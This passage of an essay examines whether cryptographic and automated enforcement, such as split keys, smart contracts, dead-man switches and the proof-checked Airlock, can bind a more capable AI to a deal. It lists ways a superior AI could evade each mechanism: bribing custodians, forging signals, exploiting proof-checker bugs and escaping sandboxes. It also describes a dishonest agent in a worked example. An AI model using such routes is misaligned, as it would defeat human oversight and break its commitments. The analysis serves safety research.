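# Whether Cryptography or Automated Enforcement Can Bind a More Capable AI

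## What it means to bind a stronger party to a promise

A promise helps the recipient only if she has reason to expect the promiser to keep it. Economists and political scientists call a promise backed by such a reason a credible commitment. The reason can be the promiser's character, a court that would punish a breach, a reputation worth protecting, or a device both sides set up beforehand.

Researchers in AI safety have applied the idea to agreements between people and AI systems. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a topic entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual deal, in which AIs agree to be safe and useful and humans promise to compensate them. Much of this research is about how people can make their own side of the bargain believable. The AI's side is harder to make believable if the AI is, or will become, more capable than the people it deals with, because it has no reason to fear a court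 that cannot reach it. This is why cryptography and machinery that enforces a deal without a judge are appealing. Examples include split keys, programs that move money automatically, and switches that trip when a signal stops.

### Paying first

The weaker party has to deliver its side of the bargain first, and by the time the stronger party's turn comes, nobody can force it to deliver. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a young AI that is indifferent to people and still weak enough for them to shut down. The humans let it grow into a superintelligence, a system far beyond them at nearly all mental work, in return for its promise to devote a good part of the universe's resources to a future they would like. Yudkowsky and Soares see no practical reason for the AI to keep that promise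 once it has grown, because it already has what it bargained for. A shorter page on the same site, *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, concludes more generally that leverage over a weak AI does not constrain the superintelligence it turns into.

The same problem arises between people. *Credible Power Sharing Agreements*, a paper on new democracies, describes a majority party that cooperates before the vote and turns repressive once it controls the state's means of coercion. A minority that expects this may start a civil war first or try to secede. European colonists broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist, though *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that some colonists mostly kept theirs. The stronger side also loses when nobody can rely on its word. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* lists missed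 trades and the resources used in arms races among the losses from unenforceable agreements.

The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational parties end up in damaging conflict: they hide information, they want something they cannot divide, or they cannot commit themselves to the terms. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay on bargaining with AIs that secretly pursue their own ends, draws on these reasons. It mostly discusses why humans have trouble committing to a deal, but notes that an AI has the same trouble when it promises not to attempt a takeover.

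An AI could avoid this problem by offering something people can check on the spot, such as evidence of its own misbehaviour. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* separates these goods from those that people can check only in retrospect, and puts restraint from takeover mostly in the second group. The AI's credibility limits how much goods in that group are worth. The news outlet Transformer says in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that an AI's promise not to kill us "seems impossible to verify".

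### Stronger in what, and since when

A party can be more capable than the humans it deals with in computing power, mathematical insight, the ability to act on physical systems, or influence over people, and having one of these advantages does not imply having the others. A superior adversary is a party with at least one of them.

With enough computing power, an AI could open any lock that yields to repeated guessing. A new mathematical method might open locks that no amount of guessing would. Most ciphers in everyday use rest on a hardness assumption, the unproven belief that nobody can solve a given mathematical problem in feasible time. An AI that can act on physical systems, by breaking into networks, running robots or cutting the power, can take the machine that holds the key without solving the mathematical problem. An AI with influence over people can instead persuade, pay or frighten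 the machine's owner.

A defence against one of these advantages may do nothing against another. For example, a longer key slows down a fast guesser but doesn't protect against a key-holder who has taken a bribe. To judge whether a particular mechanism would hold, we therefore need to know which of the four advantages it is exposed to, not just that an AI is "smarter than us".

It also matters when the AI became more capable than people. If that happened before they built the mechanism, the AI may see a flaw on the first day that no human will ever find. The risk is greater if the AI helps with the design. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that an AI clever enough to build robust safeguards is also clever enough to make them easy to bypass later.

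Now suppose the AI is weak when it makes the promise and becomes more capable afterwards. People can design and test the enforcement mechanism while they still understand it better than the AI does, but they cannot test it against the AI as it will be fifteen years later. They also cannot be sure that the more capable AI will regard the promise as its own. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare it to an adult who feels no duty to keep a promise he made at the age of four. This is a reason to favour mechanical enforcement, if it works, because a lock or a forfeit does not depend on what the AI thinks it owes.

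Most writing on deals with AIs doesn't address the most powerful AIs. *Dealmaking (AI)* lists among the typical assumptions that the AI lacks a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power that nobody could stop it. Redwood Research limits its proposal to AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. It says there is an obvious problem with more powerful AIs: if they want as much as they can get, they would ignore the offer and try to take over. An AI that keeps growing more powerful would exceed those limits well before a twenty-year promise expired.

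### Preventing, forfeiting, detecting

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as a party binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it would be impossible or would bring it a significant loss. A party can therefore be bound by preventing a breach or by making it forfeit something if it breaches. A third way is to detect the breach in time to respond.

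Prevention is the best of these ways to bind a stronger party, but it isn't possible for most promises. For example, nothing can keep a capable AI out of an open stretch of country for two decades the way a vault door keeps a thief out of a room.

Detection is easier to arrange, but it helps only if somebody still has the power to respond. Satellite pictures might show an AI's machines crossing a border, but if the AI has a large physical advantage, people may no longer be able to turn the machines back.

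Forfeiture requires less of the weaker side. The promiser pledges something it values and will lose if it breaks its word, and the holder must actually be willing to withhold it. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) calls such pledges hostages, and a medieval case shows how they can fail. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes an agreement between King Stephen of England and a baron, John Marshall, who gave his second son, William, as a guarantee. John used the respite to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could father more. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. Friedman concludes that the king had overestimated William's worth to his father. William's survival also shows that a pledge fails when its holder is unwilling to carry out the forfeit.

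Raub (2004) distinguishes three effects of voluntarily posting a bond. The bond reduces the promiser's incentive to abuse trust, compensates the other side if abuse happens, and signals something about the promiser that the other side cannot observe. The signal is weak when the promiser is a superior adversary, because an AI that expects to take its bond back by force gives up little by posting it, and the humans may have no way of knowing what it expects.

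People can use binding devices for harm as easily as for good. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better when the criminal can credibly commit to restoring them.

### An archive and five custodians

Suppose an AI promises to leave a certain region alone for twenty years. It will send no machines there, open no mines, and not interfere with the inhabitants. In return, the humans immediately give something up, perhaps their opposition to its projects elsewhere. As security, the AI puts up its claim to an archive that it wants and cannot recreate, such as detailed records of events that will not happen again. The humans encrypt the archive, erase every readable copy, and split the key among five custodians, which can be people, institutions or devices. Each custodian holds one share, and rebuilding the key takes at least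 three shares.

If the AI stays out of the region for twenty years, three or more custodians combine their shares and give it the key. If it enters the region, at least three custodians destroy their shares, which leaves too few to rebuild the key, so the archive is permanently lost. The AI may keep a copy of the encrypted file throughout, since it can't read the file without the key. Real proposals have a similar structure. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* considers a deal in which AIs promise to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and humans pay them later, after verifying that the AIs complied and would spend the payment acceptably.

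The scheme uses three cryptographic tools. Encryption scrambles the archive so that only someone with the right key can read it. Digital signatures let the custodians prove that an order to release or destroy the archive comes from them. A custodian signs an order by using a secret key to compute a number from it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that order. A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. If the humans publish the archive's hash on the first day, the AI can check on the last day that it has received the same file.

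### When keeping the promise pays

Whether this arrangement binds the AI depends on a comparison, which a simple formula can illustrate with hypothetical numbers. The formula describes a situation similar to the Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to honour or abuse that trust. *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of research on pledges, uses the game to show how a pledge can bind the trusted player.

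Let V be the value of the archive to the AI, and G what it would gain by breaking its promise and taking the region. Let a be the chance that an AI that keeps its promise gets the archive, and c the chance that an AI that breaks its promise captures the archive anyway. Keeping yields aV on average, and breaking yields G + cV. The AI does better by keeping when aV exceeds G + cV, or, with the terms rearranged, when

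**(a − c) × V > G**

We call this the keeping condition. If V is 100, G is 60, a is 0.95 and c is 0.05, the left side is 0.9 × 100 = 90, which exceeds 60, so the promise holds. Either of two changes that sound quite different would be enough to break it.

| Situation | Keeping yields aV | Breaking yields G + cV | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 100, c = 0.05 | 95 | 65 | Yes |
| c rises to 0.5 | 95 | 110 | No |
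| V falls to 50 | 47.5 | 62.5 | No |

In the middle row, the AI has found a way to get the key that works half the time. In the bottom row, it has learned to recreate much of the archive without obtaining the key or influencing the custodians. It keeps that part whether or not it honours the deal, so only the rest is still at stake. This is King Stephen's mistake again, except that here the pledge was valuable when the parties signed and lost value later.

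If only one of the four numbers changes from its starting value, the promise holds as long as c stays below 0.35, V above about 67, a above 0.65, or G below 90. Any argument about whether such a mechanism can work concerns one or more of these four terms. Codebreaking, seized hardware and corrupted custodians all raise c. False alarms, lost shares and dishonest humans lower a. Growth in what the AI can do may lower V, as in the table, and may also raise G, because a more capable AI can get more out of the region.

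Only the difference between a and c matters. An archive that the AI will get whether or not it keeps its promise does not bind it, and neither does one that it will never get. If c were larger than a, pledging a more valuable archive would make breaking the promise more attractive.

The chance a depends on the humans. *Money transfers versus hostages as guarantors of contractual performance* starts from the familiar problem that whoever holds a cash bond is tempted to allege a breach just to seize the money. The traditional remedy is a pledge worth less to its holder than to its giver, and an archive that custodians can only release or destroy fits that description. Yet the paper finds that such a pledge has no advantage over cash unless something else, such as a court or the holder's reputation, keeps the holder honest. Choosing the right object is therefore not enough to make the chance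 a high.

*A very simple model of AI dealmaking* instead considers when a human promise of payment would motivate an AI, and reaches a condition closely related to the keeping condition. The AI in the model wants exactly seventeen tungsten cubes on the moon on Christmas Day 2100. If it complies, it gets them as long as nobody wrongly judges it defiant and the humans pay. If it defies, it can get them by taking over and building them, or by failing to take over, escaping notice, and collecting the payment anyway. The second route, called a double-dip in the paper, corresponds to cV, and the chance of getting the cubes by takeover corresponds to G.

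Consider a simplified version of this deal with no risk of mutual destruction, in which the humans always honour the deal and can build the cubes as surely as the AI could. If monitors catch 90% of defiant AIs and wrongly accuse 5% of compliant ones, the AI does better by complying until its chance of a successful takeover passes about 94%. That threshold is surprisingly high, largely because the AI cares only about whether the cubes exist. But a superior adversary may well exceed it, and the humans then have nothing left to offer, because an AI that has taken over can build its own cubes.

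The archive is meant to be different because an AI that had won everything else would still need three shares of the key. The pledge might therefore still bind it. The scheme depends on there being something the AI can't get through power alone, so it matters a great deal whether the AI can capture or recreate the archive.

The keeping condition leaves out any dislike the AI may have of breaking promises, and any reason it may have for wanting people to believe it in future. It also omits delay. An AI that discounts the future at 5% a year values a delivery twenty years off at about 38 instead of 100, and 0.9 × 38 is about 34, far short of 60. If G stayed the same, the pledge would begin to bind with about eight years left to run. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* lists the same weakness among its limitations, but says it is partly offset because a longer wait probably gives people time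 to judge compliance better.

### Kernel and context

A deal can also satisfy every term of the formula on paper and still fail to secure what the humans wanted. For example, a parent might buy a child a video game on condition that the child doesn't play it during exam week, and they lock the game and the console in a safe with a time delay. The parent can inspect the safe, try the lock and watch the timer run. After that, she doesn't have to trust the child to resist the locked game, but she still has to trust that the safe is sound and that the child won't play at a friend's house.

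The safe is the kernel of this arrangement, the mechanism that enforces the deal. The context is everything that must be true of the world for the mechanism to secure what the deal was for, such as the absence of a friend with a console or a second copy of the game. People can usually inspect and test a kernel. They know the context more loosely, as they know neighbours and institutions, and can rarely be as sure of it.

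In the AI's deal, the kernel is the cipher, the split key and the rule for releasing the key. The context includes more conditions. No readable copy of the archive may survive on a forgotten backup disk, and the AI must continue to want the archive. At least three custodians must be willing to destroy something irreplaceable if it comes to that, as Stephen was not. The phrase "leave the region alone" must also cover ways of ruining the region without entering it, such as damming the river upstream or paying local people to dig.

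Mathematical proof can make a kernel much stronger without making the context it depends on any more reliable. *Lean-Verified Handshake* presents a "commitment kernel" for AI agents, with proofs checked by computer in the proof language Lean. The kernel relies on an oracle, a source that reports what has happened outside the program, and the proofs have to assume that the oracle's reports are true. The paper states this assumption explicitly and gives an example that violates it to show that the requirement is real. A proof can do little more than this, because someone has to check an actual oracle's reports by observing the events themselves.

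The safe also differs from its alternatives in when it gives assurance. With the safe, the parent can verify in advance that the child can't play on that console. An app that alerts her whenever someone starts the game would tell her only after the child has begun playing, which is useful only if she can still do something about it. The archive combines both kinds of assurance, since people can verify before the deal starts that the encryption is sound and that five custodians hold valid shares, but can verify only afterwards, year by year, that the AI has stayed out. The custodians can withhold the key only for a breach they have heard about. If nobody notices an intrusion for twenty years, they will hand over the archive on schedule, so c has to include the chance of a well-hidden breach as well as the chance of a stolen key.

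## What smart contracts, split keys and dead-man switches enforce

The parties could give the AI's pledge to five custodians, to a program on a shared ledger, or to a device that acts when a signal stops. Each arrangement can hold only certain kinds of things, and the three differ in what happens if no one acts.

### A deposit on a ledger

In *Regulating AGI*, the AI researcher Omohundro traces the smart contract to Nick Szabo, who in 1997 described contracts that would be enforced by hardware or software instead of by law. Today the term mostly refers to programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly by running the same programs and agreeing on the results. A smart contract moves digital assets when the conditions written in its code are met.

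Suppose the AI pledges money instead of the archive. A smart contract could hold the deposit as follows:

1. The parties publish a program on the ledger. It contains the public keys of the five custodians and a date twenty years away.
2. The AI transfers coins worth 100 to the program. After that, neither side can move the coins except as the code allows.
3. If three custodians sign a message reporting that the AI has entered the region, the program sends the coins to an address for which nobody has a key, so nobody can ever spend them.
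4. If the date passes without such a message, the program returns the coins to the AI.

Because the forfeited coins go to nobody, the humans gain no money by inventing a breach. The program also imposes the penalty automatically, so no one can lose their nerve, as King Stephen did. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) classes blockchains as a kind of trusted computer, a system that aims to guarantee that a correctly written program does what its code specifies. The paper adds that blockchains are unusually hard to shut down. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although some other chains have had several.

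These guarantees cover only entries on the ledger. A smart contract can transfer a token that represents a factory, but the AI's robots stay in the building until somebody removes them. For the same reason, the guarantees don't cover land or people.

An ordinary smart contract can hold the money, but it can't keep the archive's key secret. Allen and colleagues point out that blockchains don't keep data confidential by default, so if the parties put the key in the contract, the AI could read it.

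A money deposit is a weak way to bind a more capable adversary. An AI that loses its deposit can earn another, and if it becomes able to take what it would have bought, the money may be worth little to it. V, the deposit's value to the AI, then falls even though the balance on the ledger stays the same. A separate risk is that the people who run the ledger rewrite it, as Ethereum's did in 2016 to reverse a theft.

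The program may also contain an error. Omohundro notes that many organisations pay for mathematical verification of their smart contracts because mistakes cost participants money. AI can help either side look for these mistakes. In ordinary software, he reports, AI agents in the CyberGym project found 15 previously unknown flaws in the latest versions of large programs. For smart contracts, Allen and colleagues describe extensive research on using AI to detect faulty or fraudulent code, and judge that the methods work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. The AI in our example has twenty years to study a public program, and if it finds a way to withdraw the deposit early, c rises towards 1.

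### Whoever controls the report

Even a flawless program can't observe the region directly. It acts on a report from an oracle, in this example the custodians' signed message. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can guarantee that data came from a particular weather site, but not that the site is right about rain in New York. A source's reputation is often good evidence that its data are accurate, but the program has no way to check.

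Whoever controls the report therefore controls where the deposit goes, even when the code runs exactly as written. If the AI takes the region and keeps three custodians from signing, it gets its deposit back. If an enemy of the AI obtains three false signatures, the AI loses its deposit despite having kept its word.

Suppose the keeping condition has the same values as before, with V at 100, G at 60, a at 0.95, and a 5% chance that a breach goes unreported by accident. Let q be the chance that the AI can deliberately suppress a report the custodians would otherwise have made. Then c is 0.05 + 0.95q, and the promise stops holding once q passes about 32%, a calculation that doesn't depend on the quality of the code.

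Depending on its advantages, an AI could suppress the report by feeding false images to the sensors, bribing or frightening the custodians, or stealing their signing keys. It could also do harm that the report doesn't cover. A program acts on a yes-or-no condition, such as whether the AI has entered a region, and the accurate answer would still be no if the AI dammed the river upstream.

Some promises can be enforced without an oracle because the ledger already contains every relevant fact. For example, an AI could promise not to spend certain coins before a certain date, and the program would not release them until then. But few of the promises people would want from a powerful AI concern coins.

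### The collapse of Terra

An arrangement can fail even when its code has no errors and nobody falsifies a report. Terra, a blockchain project designed in 2018, had a coin called UST that was meant to stay worth one dollar. No dollars backed it. Instead, a smart contract let anyone exchange one UST for one dollar's worth of a second coin, LUNA, or the reverse. If UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, exchange it for a dollar's worth of LUNA, and keep the two cents. Each trade removed a UST from circulation, which pushed UST's price back up.

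This worked while people wanted LUNA. For each UST it took in, the contract had to issue only a fiftieth of a coin when LUNA was at 50 dollars, but twenty coins when it was at five cents. When confidence weakened in 2022, holders rushed to exchange their UST. The contract issued more LUNA in return, which pushed the price down further, so each later exchange required even more coins. The collapse wiped out about $45 billion of market value in less than a week.

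The contract had followed its code throughout, so in the terms used earlier, the kernel worked. The context failed because the arrangement depended on a belief about LUNA's value that code could not secure. A deposit has the same weakness. If the AI's coins lose half their value, the contract still holds all of them, but with the earlier numbers they are no longer worth enough to bind the AI.

### Three shares out of five

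Unlike a public ledger, the custodians can keep a key secret by splitting it among themselves. At the end of the twenty years, the AI gets the key only if three of them agree that it has kept its promise. A similar split would let any three custodians jointly sign an order, such as one letting the AI's ships use a port, but the signature would have an effect only while it still controlled the port's gates.

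This arrangement still has an oracle, because the custodians judge whether a breach has occurred. That makes it more flexible than a program. Custodians who see a dam going up on the river can decide that it breaks the deal, even if nobody thought of dams when the deal was written. But the AI can also try to influence their judgement directly, and its chance of success depends on how independent the custodians are.

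If the custodians do nothing, the archive stays locked, so an AI that has broken its promise gains nothing from their inaction. The custodians still have a reason to destroy their shares, because the AI could bargain for any that remain intact. After taking the region, it could offer them money, medicine or safety in return for the key, and some of those offers might be hard to refuse.

Destruction has a drawback too. If one of the AI's machines strays over the border in the third year and the custodians destroy the archive, the AI has no further reason to stay out for the other seventeen years.

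The parties could reduce this problem by dividing the archive into twenty parts, each with its own key, and releasing one part a year. The custodians could then punish a small breach with a small loss, and the AI wouldn't have to wait two decades for its first reward. But the stake shrinks with each release. If every part is worth 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the unreleased parts are worth 65 after the seventh release, and 0.9 × 65 is 58.5, slightly less than the 60 that the AI would gain by breaking its promise. The schedule works better if G shrinks as well, as it would if the AI gained only the extra years of using the region, but it works badly if the region contains something valuable that the AI can seize in a day.

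### When the signal stops

A dead-man switch triggers an action unless someone keeps preventing it. The name comes from devices such as the handle that a train driver must keep pressed, which stops the train if he collapses and lets go. In our example, a sealed device could hold the archive's key while a monitoring station near the region sends it a signed all-clear every week. If a week passes without the signal, the device erases the key.

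A dead-man switch helps when a holder is reluctant to carry out a forfeit, because he only has to stop sending a signal rather than destroy an irreplaceable archive himself. It also protects against an attack on the station that sends the signal, because an AI that destroys the station destroys its own pledge.

The drawback is that false alarms lower a. Weekly signals over twenty years total 1,040. If each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to arrive, the chance that all of them arrive is 0.999 to the power of 1,040, or about 35%, so an honest AI would lose the archive about two times in three. With the other numbers unchanged, a has to stay above 0.65, so no more than about one signal in 2,400 can fail.

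Erasing the key only after three missed signals in a row reduces the risk of a false alarm over the whole term to about one in a million, if failures are independent. But a war or a long power cut can silence a station for a month, so failures aren't always independent. The longer wait also gives an AI that has already crossed the border more time to find the device and extract the key.

An AI that has broken its promise wants this switch to keep receiving the all-clear, so it would forge the signal or take over the station. Someone else, such as a rival who wants the AI to lose the archive, might block the signal. An AI that expects such sabotage has less reason to accept the deal or keep to it.

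The other kind of switch punishes a broken promise by releasing something that harms the AI. For example, the device might store a description of a weakness in the AI's defences and publish it when the signal stops. Let H be the harm to the AI, a the chance that it escapes the harm if it keeps its promise, and c the chance that it escapes if it breaks its promise. On average, the AI loses (1 − a)H by keeping its promise and gets G − (1 − c)H by breaking it. It does better by keeping its promise when (a − c) × H exceeds G, which is the keeping condition with H in place of V.

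The two switches follow the same formula but respond very differently to sabotage. An AI that destroys the first device loses its archive, but destroying the second frees it from the constraint. The second device must also get a message out to the world, perhaps through networks the AI controls, whereas the first can erase a key without contacting anyone. The AI could therefore attack the second device by keeping the all-clear coming in, blocking the publication, or both.

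False alarms are also worse with a switch that publishes an AI's weakness. A mistaken publication exposes an AI that has kept its word, cannot be undone, and may let other people exploit the weakness. Even an AI that intends to honour the deal would want to get rid of the switch, which brings it no benefit and could harm it by mistake. I expect a switch that destroys a pledge to be the better choice in nearly every deal where a suitable pledge exists.

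| Device | What it can hold | If nobody acts | How a breaker could avoid the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | Coins, tokens | It returns the deposit on the final date | Suppress the report, or exploit an error in the code |
| Split key | Secrets, power to sign orders | The archive stays locked | Win over three custodians, or steal three shares |
| Switch that destroys the pledge | A key or other secret | It erases the key | Forge the all-clear, or extract the key first |
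| Switch that releases harm | Damaging information | It publishes the information | Forge the all-clear, block publication, or smash the device |

### A proof for every action

All these devices punish a breach after it happens. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design that tries to make a breach impossible. An AI agent must attach a mathematical proof to each action it requests, showing that the action cannot break the agreement. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if it is correct. The agent runs inside the Airlock and has no other way to act.

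Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and keeps 300 euros in escrow until the agent finishes the job. If the consulate refuses the visa or thirty days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

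The agent in the example is dishonest. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the request because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the first answer is on record. It then books a different hotel with a rating of 8 for 900 euros. When it tries to follow an emailed instruction to send the passport to a strange address, the Airlock rejects that request too. The agent also tries to claim its fee before the visa has come through, and fails. Once the consulate has granted the visa and the agent has booked all three nights, the agent proves that it has finished the job, and the Airlock releases the 300 euros without giving the family a chance to refuse payment.

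At no point does the Airlock have to work out what the agent is up to. It only constructs a statement and checks whether the agent has proved it. Let v be what the agent can currently see, and let C(s) mean that a state of affairs s complies with the contract. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the model of the tool in use, a request i made in state s could lead to state s′. Leaving out some details, the agent must prove that

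**for all s and s′, if s looks like v, C(s) holds and D(i, s, s′) holds, then C(s′) holds.**

The result complies regardless of what the agent can't see or what the tool might do. With 900 euros already committed, a booking capped at 1,000 satisfies the budget clause because the total can't exceed 1,900. A booking capped at 1,200 could bring the total to 2,100, which is over budget, so no valid proof of compliance exists.

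The agent must also prove that the model covers the request. Otherwise a request for which the model allows no outcome would pass automatically, since a claim about every outcome is true when there are none. Because the world changes while the agent looks for a proof, the statement to be proved can cover a limited number of rounds of the Airlock's control routine. That routine runs between the agent's actions and ends the contract before the deadline if necessary.

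Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract then holds at every instant, for every agent and every sequence of requests and proofs, including malicious ones. The proof is by induction. The contract begins in a compliant state, each operation begins where the last one ended, and every operation that begins in a compliant state remains compliant throughout. They also prove that the Airlock pays out only if the agent has reached the goal, and that a contract with a deadline starts to close by that deadline. They have checked the mathematics in the proof language Lean.

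The design would help enforce the humans' side of a bargain as well as the AI's. An AI that could prove it had met the terms would be paid without needing anyone's consent, which would raise *a*. But the theorem does not guarantee that the payment arrives, because a bank or other outside service may fail to complete it.

### What the theorem assumes

To apply this to the region, suppose the AI's mining machines accept orders only from an Airlock, and the contract requires every machine to stay at least ten kilometres from the border. The theorem depends on seven assumptions, and the last column gives an example of how a superior adversary might attack each one.

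| Assumption | What must be true | A possible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | Find an error in the checker and write a false proof that exploits it |
| Coverage | The model of each tool includes everything the tool could do | Park a machine where it will slide downhill after its engine stops |
| Start and control | The contract starts in a compliant state, and the control routine keeps it there | Create an emergency for which the routine has no safe response |
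| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs its program exactly as specified | Alter the computer that runs it |
| Fidelity | The Airlock's records match the world | Send the machines false position signals |
| Adequacy | Complying with the clauses gives people the protection they wanted | Dam the river from fifteen kilometres away |
| Isolation | The AI can act only through the Airlock | Build other machines, or persuade somebody to act for it |

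Ciliberto and colleagues emphasise that none of these assumptions depends on the agent's intentions, so people can justify them once and reuse the justification for every agent. That is an advantage over trying to train an agent to be trustworthy. But whether the assumptions hold may well depend on the agent's abilities. A sandbox that confines one agent might not confine a more capable one, and a more capable agent might find an effect of a tool that people had not listed.

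Isolation is the hardest assumption to satisfy in the region deal. An AI travel agent can do its whole job inside a sandbox, but an AI that runs mines and factories for twenty years already acts in the world and could build a machine that the Airlock doesn't control.

The paper allows for agents with some outside access, provided that the models cover everything any agent could do with it. It also explains that if an agent's outside access lets it violate the contract during any operation, the agent can never prove that an operation is safe, so the Airlock can't authorise anything. An AI that can send an unregistered machine across the border at any moment has this kind of access.

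An AI could also get around isolation more subtly, by influencing people. If the contract lets the AI send messages, a model of the messaging tool can list who received which document, but it would also have to account for whatever the recipients do next. Suppose a persuasive letter might lead one of them to drive a bulldozer into the region. If the model includes that possibility, the AI can't send the letter, and if the model leaves it out, the theorem no longer applies.

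An AI can exploit the wording of a contract even if it never leaves the sandbox. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. They suggest using AI systems to draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language, and search for outcomes that comply with the contract but that nobody wanted. They also warn that a party may propose clauses that look consistent but favour itself. If the other party is much better at spotting such consequences, the humans need help from a system that is nearly as capable and isn't on that party's side. The length of formal contracts makes this harder. Omohundro reports that a formal description is usually four to ten times as long as the informal one.

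Some clauses require a judgement that no formula captures, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties agree in advance on an expert, which can be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. This is the oracle problem again, because the Airlock's record shows which procedure gave the answer but not whether the answer was right. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could write a hotel's description to win a good rating. A more capable adversary would presumably be very good at writing such descriptions.

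The proposal's practical value is also unknown. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether people can write adequate contracts and agents can find the proofs in time and with reasonable resources.

### Checking and finding

The design's main attraction is that the weaker party gets the easier job. Finding a proof may take a long search and ingenuity, but checking one only means confirming that each step follows from the rules. For example, it takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 and 97 do.

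A gap in mathematical ability need not matter, because people can rely on the checker without understanding how an AI found its proof or being able to find one themselves. A more capable AI will prove more true statements, which lets it do more within the contract. But no amount of ability produces a valid proof of a false statement, so a sound checker would reject a superintelligence's invalid proofs as reliably as anyone else's. However, greater ability also helps an AI find errors in the checker.

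Proof checkers contain errors. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for flaws in proof assistants, the programs mathematicians use to write and check formal proofs. He found seven soundness errors in one of them, Rocq, each of which could make it accept a proof of something false. The errors were in the software that implements the rules, not in the underlying logic, and the developers fixed them. In Lean, another proof assistant, his search found only lesser flaws in the official core checker, the small program that makes the final check of each proof.

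That result seemed to support Lean's design. Carneiro says Lean's creators wanted a simpler core partly because reports of soundness errors in Rocq kept appearing. But in July 2026, Lean's developers had to correct two soundness errors in Lean within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, another AI model. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting this error required running a malicious program in the same process as the checker, where an attacker already had simpler ways to cheat. The error did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking proofs from a dishonest source.

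The second error was more serious because it got past that procedure as well. The usual protection against an error in one checker is to run several written by different people. A June presentation by Lean (2026) lists independent checkers written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and argues that disagreements between them expose errors that a single checker would miss. One independent checker, nanoda, did not share the second error. But according to notes on the correction from Lean (2026), Ramana Kumar, who had discovered the second error, showed that a single proof could exploit the error in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda at the same time.

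Kumar's demonstration matters for deals with a superior adversary because such an adversary can look for a flaw in each of two checkers and write one proof that exploits both. If errors were random, two different checkers would rarely fail on the same proof, so a second checker would add a lot of safety. More checkers still make the adversary's task harder, but by much less than a calculation based on random failures would suggest.

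Errors outside the core checker can be just as damaging. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a tiny, invalid proof of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. The fault was in a function that cuts up strings of text, and the firm found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. In another case, *log who watches the watchers* describes a file-compression program whose developers had proved that its compression and decompression worked. A 156-byte file falsely labelled as containing an enormous amount of data could still crash the program, because the proofs didn't cover the code that reads a file's header.

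Proof checkers are still useful. People found and corrected these errors, which made the checkers stronger, and AI speeds up that work. For a twenty-year promise, the harder question is who may change the checker after the parties have signed. If nobody may, an error found in the fifth year stays unfixed for the other fifteen. If somebody may, the AI can try to influence that person or slip a flaw into a correction. Smart contracts raise the same question, and I don't see a way to avoid it.

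### The case for provable contracts

Omohundro is much more optimistic about where this leads. He expects AI that thinks at a human level by 2030, and thinks it will defeat today's computer security, hide its origin, and make lawsuits useless for controlling it. But he argues that the same AI will be extremely good at proving theorems, and that people can use this ability to build "provable contracts", a more general form of smart contract that constrains the actions of AI systems as well as transfers of coins.

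People have known how to prove programs correct since Alan Turing's work in 1949, but they rarely do it because it is so laborious. If AI makes such proofs easy, ordinary software could lose most of the flaws that attackers now rely on. Proofs can also help with some hardware weaknesses. Certain patterns of memory access can flip bits in a memory chip and defeat its protections, and Omohundro suggests that AI could write code that provably never uses those patterns.

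He also makes a strong argument against relying on human approval for each action. People are too slow to supervise a very capable AI, which can also manipulate, bribe or blackmail them. He would have people write the rules in advance and machinery enforce them. In the archive example, this would give the AI much less opportunity to influence the custodians, although it could still try to influence whoever writes the rules or supplies the reports.

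The approach looks most promising where the rules are precise and the AI must act through equipment that other people control. For example, a laboratory that synthesises DNA could refuse any order that doesn't come with a proof that it meets the safety rules. Omohundro accepts that stating such rules formally across engineering, physics and other fields will take enormous effort, though he expects AI to do much of the work by translating existing textbooks.

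Omohundro says people may be able to get trustworthy results from AI systems and computers they don't trust, but no proof can remove the need for secure hardware to check those results and act on them. Large data centres rely on guards and fences to keep intruders away from that hardware, and he expects them to need stronger protection as robots improve.

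## The argument that enforcement rests on control of hardware

Smart contracts and split keys need guards and fences as much as data centres do, because a program has no effect until some machine runs it. This fact is the starting point of an argument against every kind of automated enforcement:

1. Every enforcement mechanism runs on machines and keeps its keys in devices or in people.
2. Whoever controls those machines and people decides what the mechanism does.
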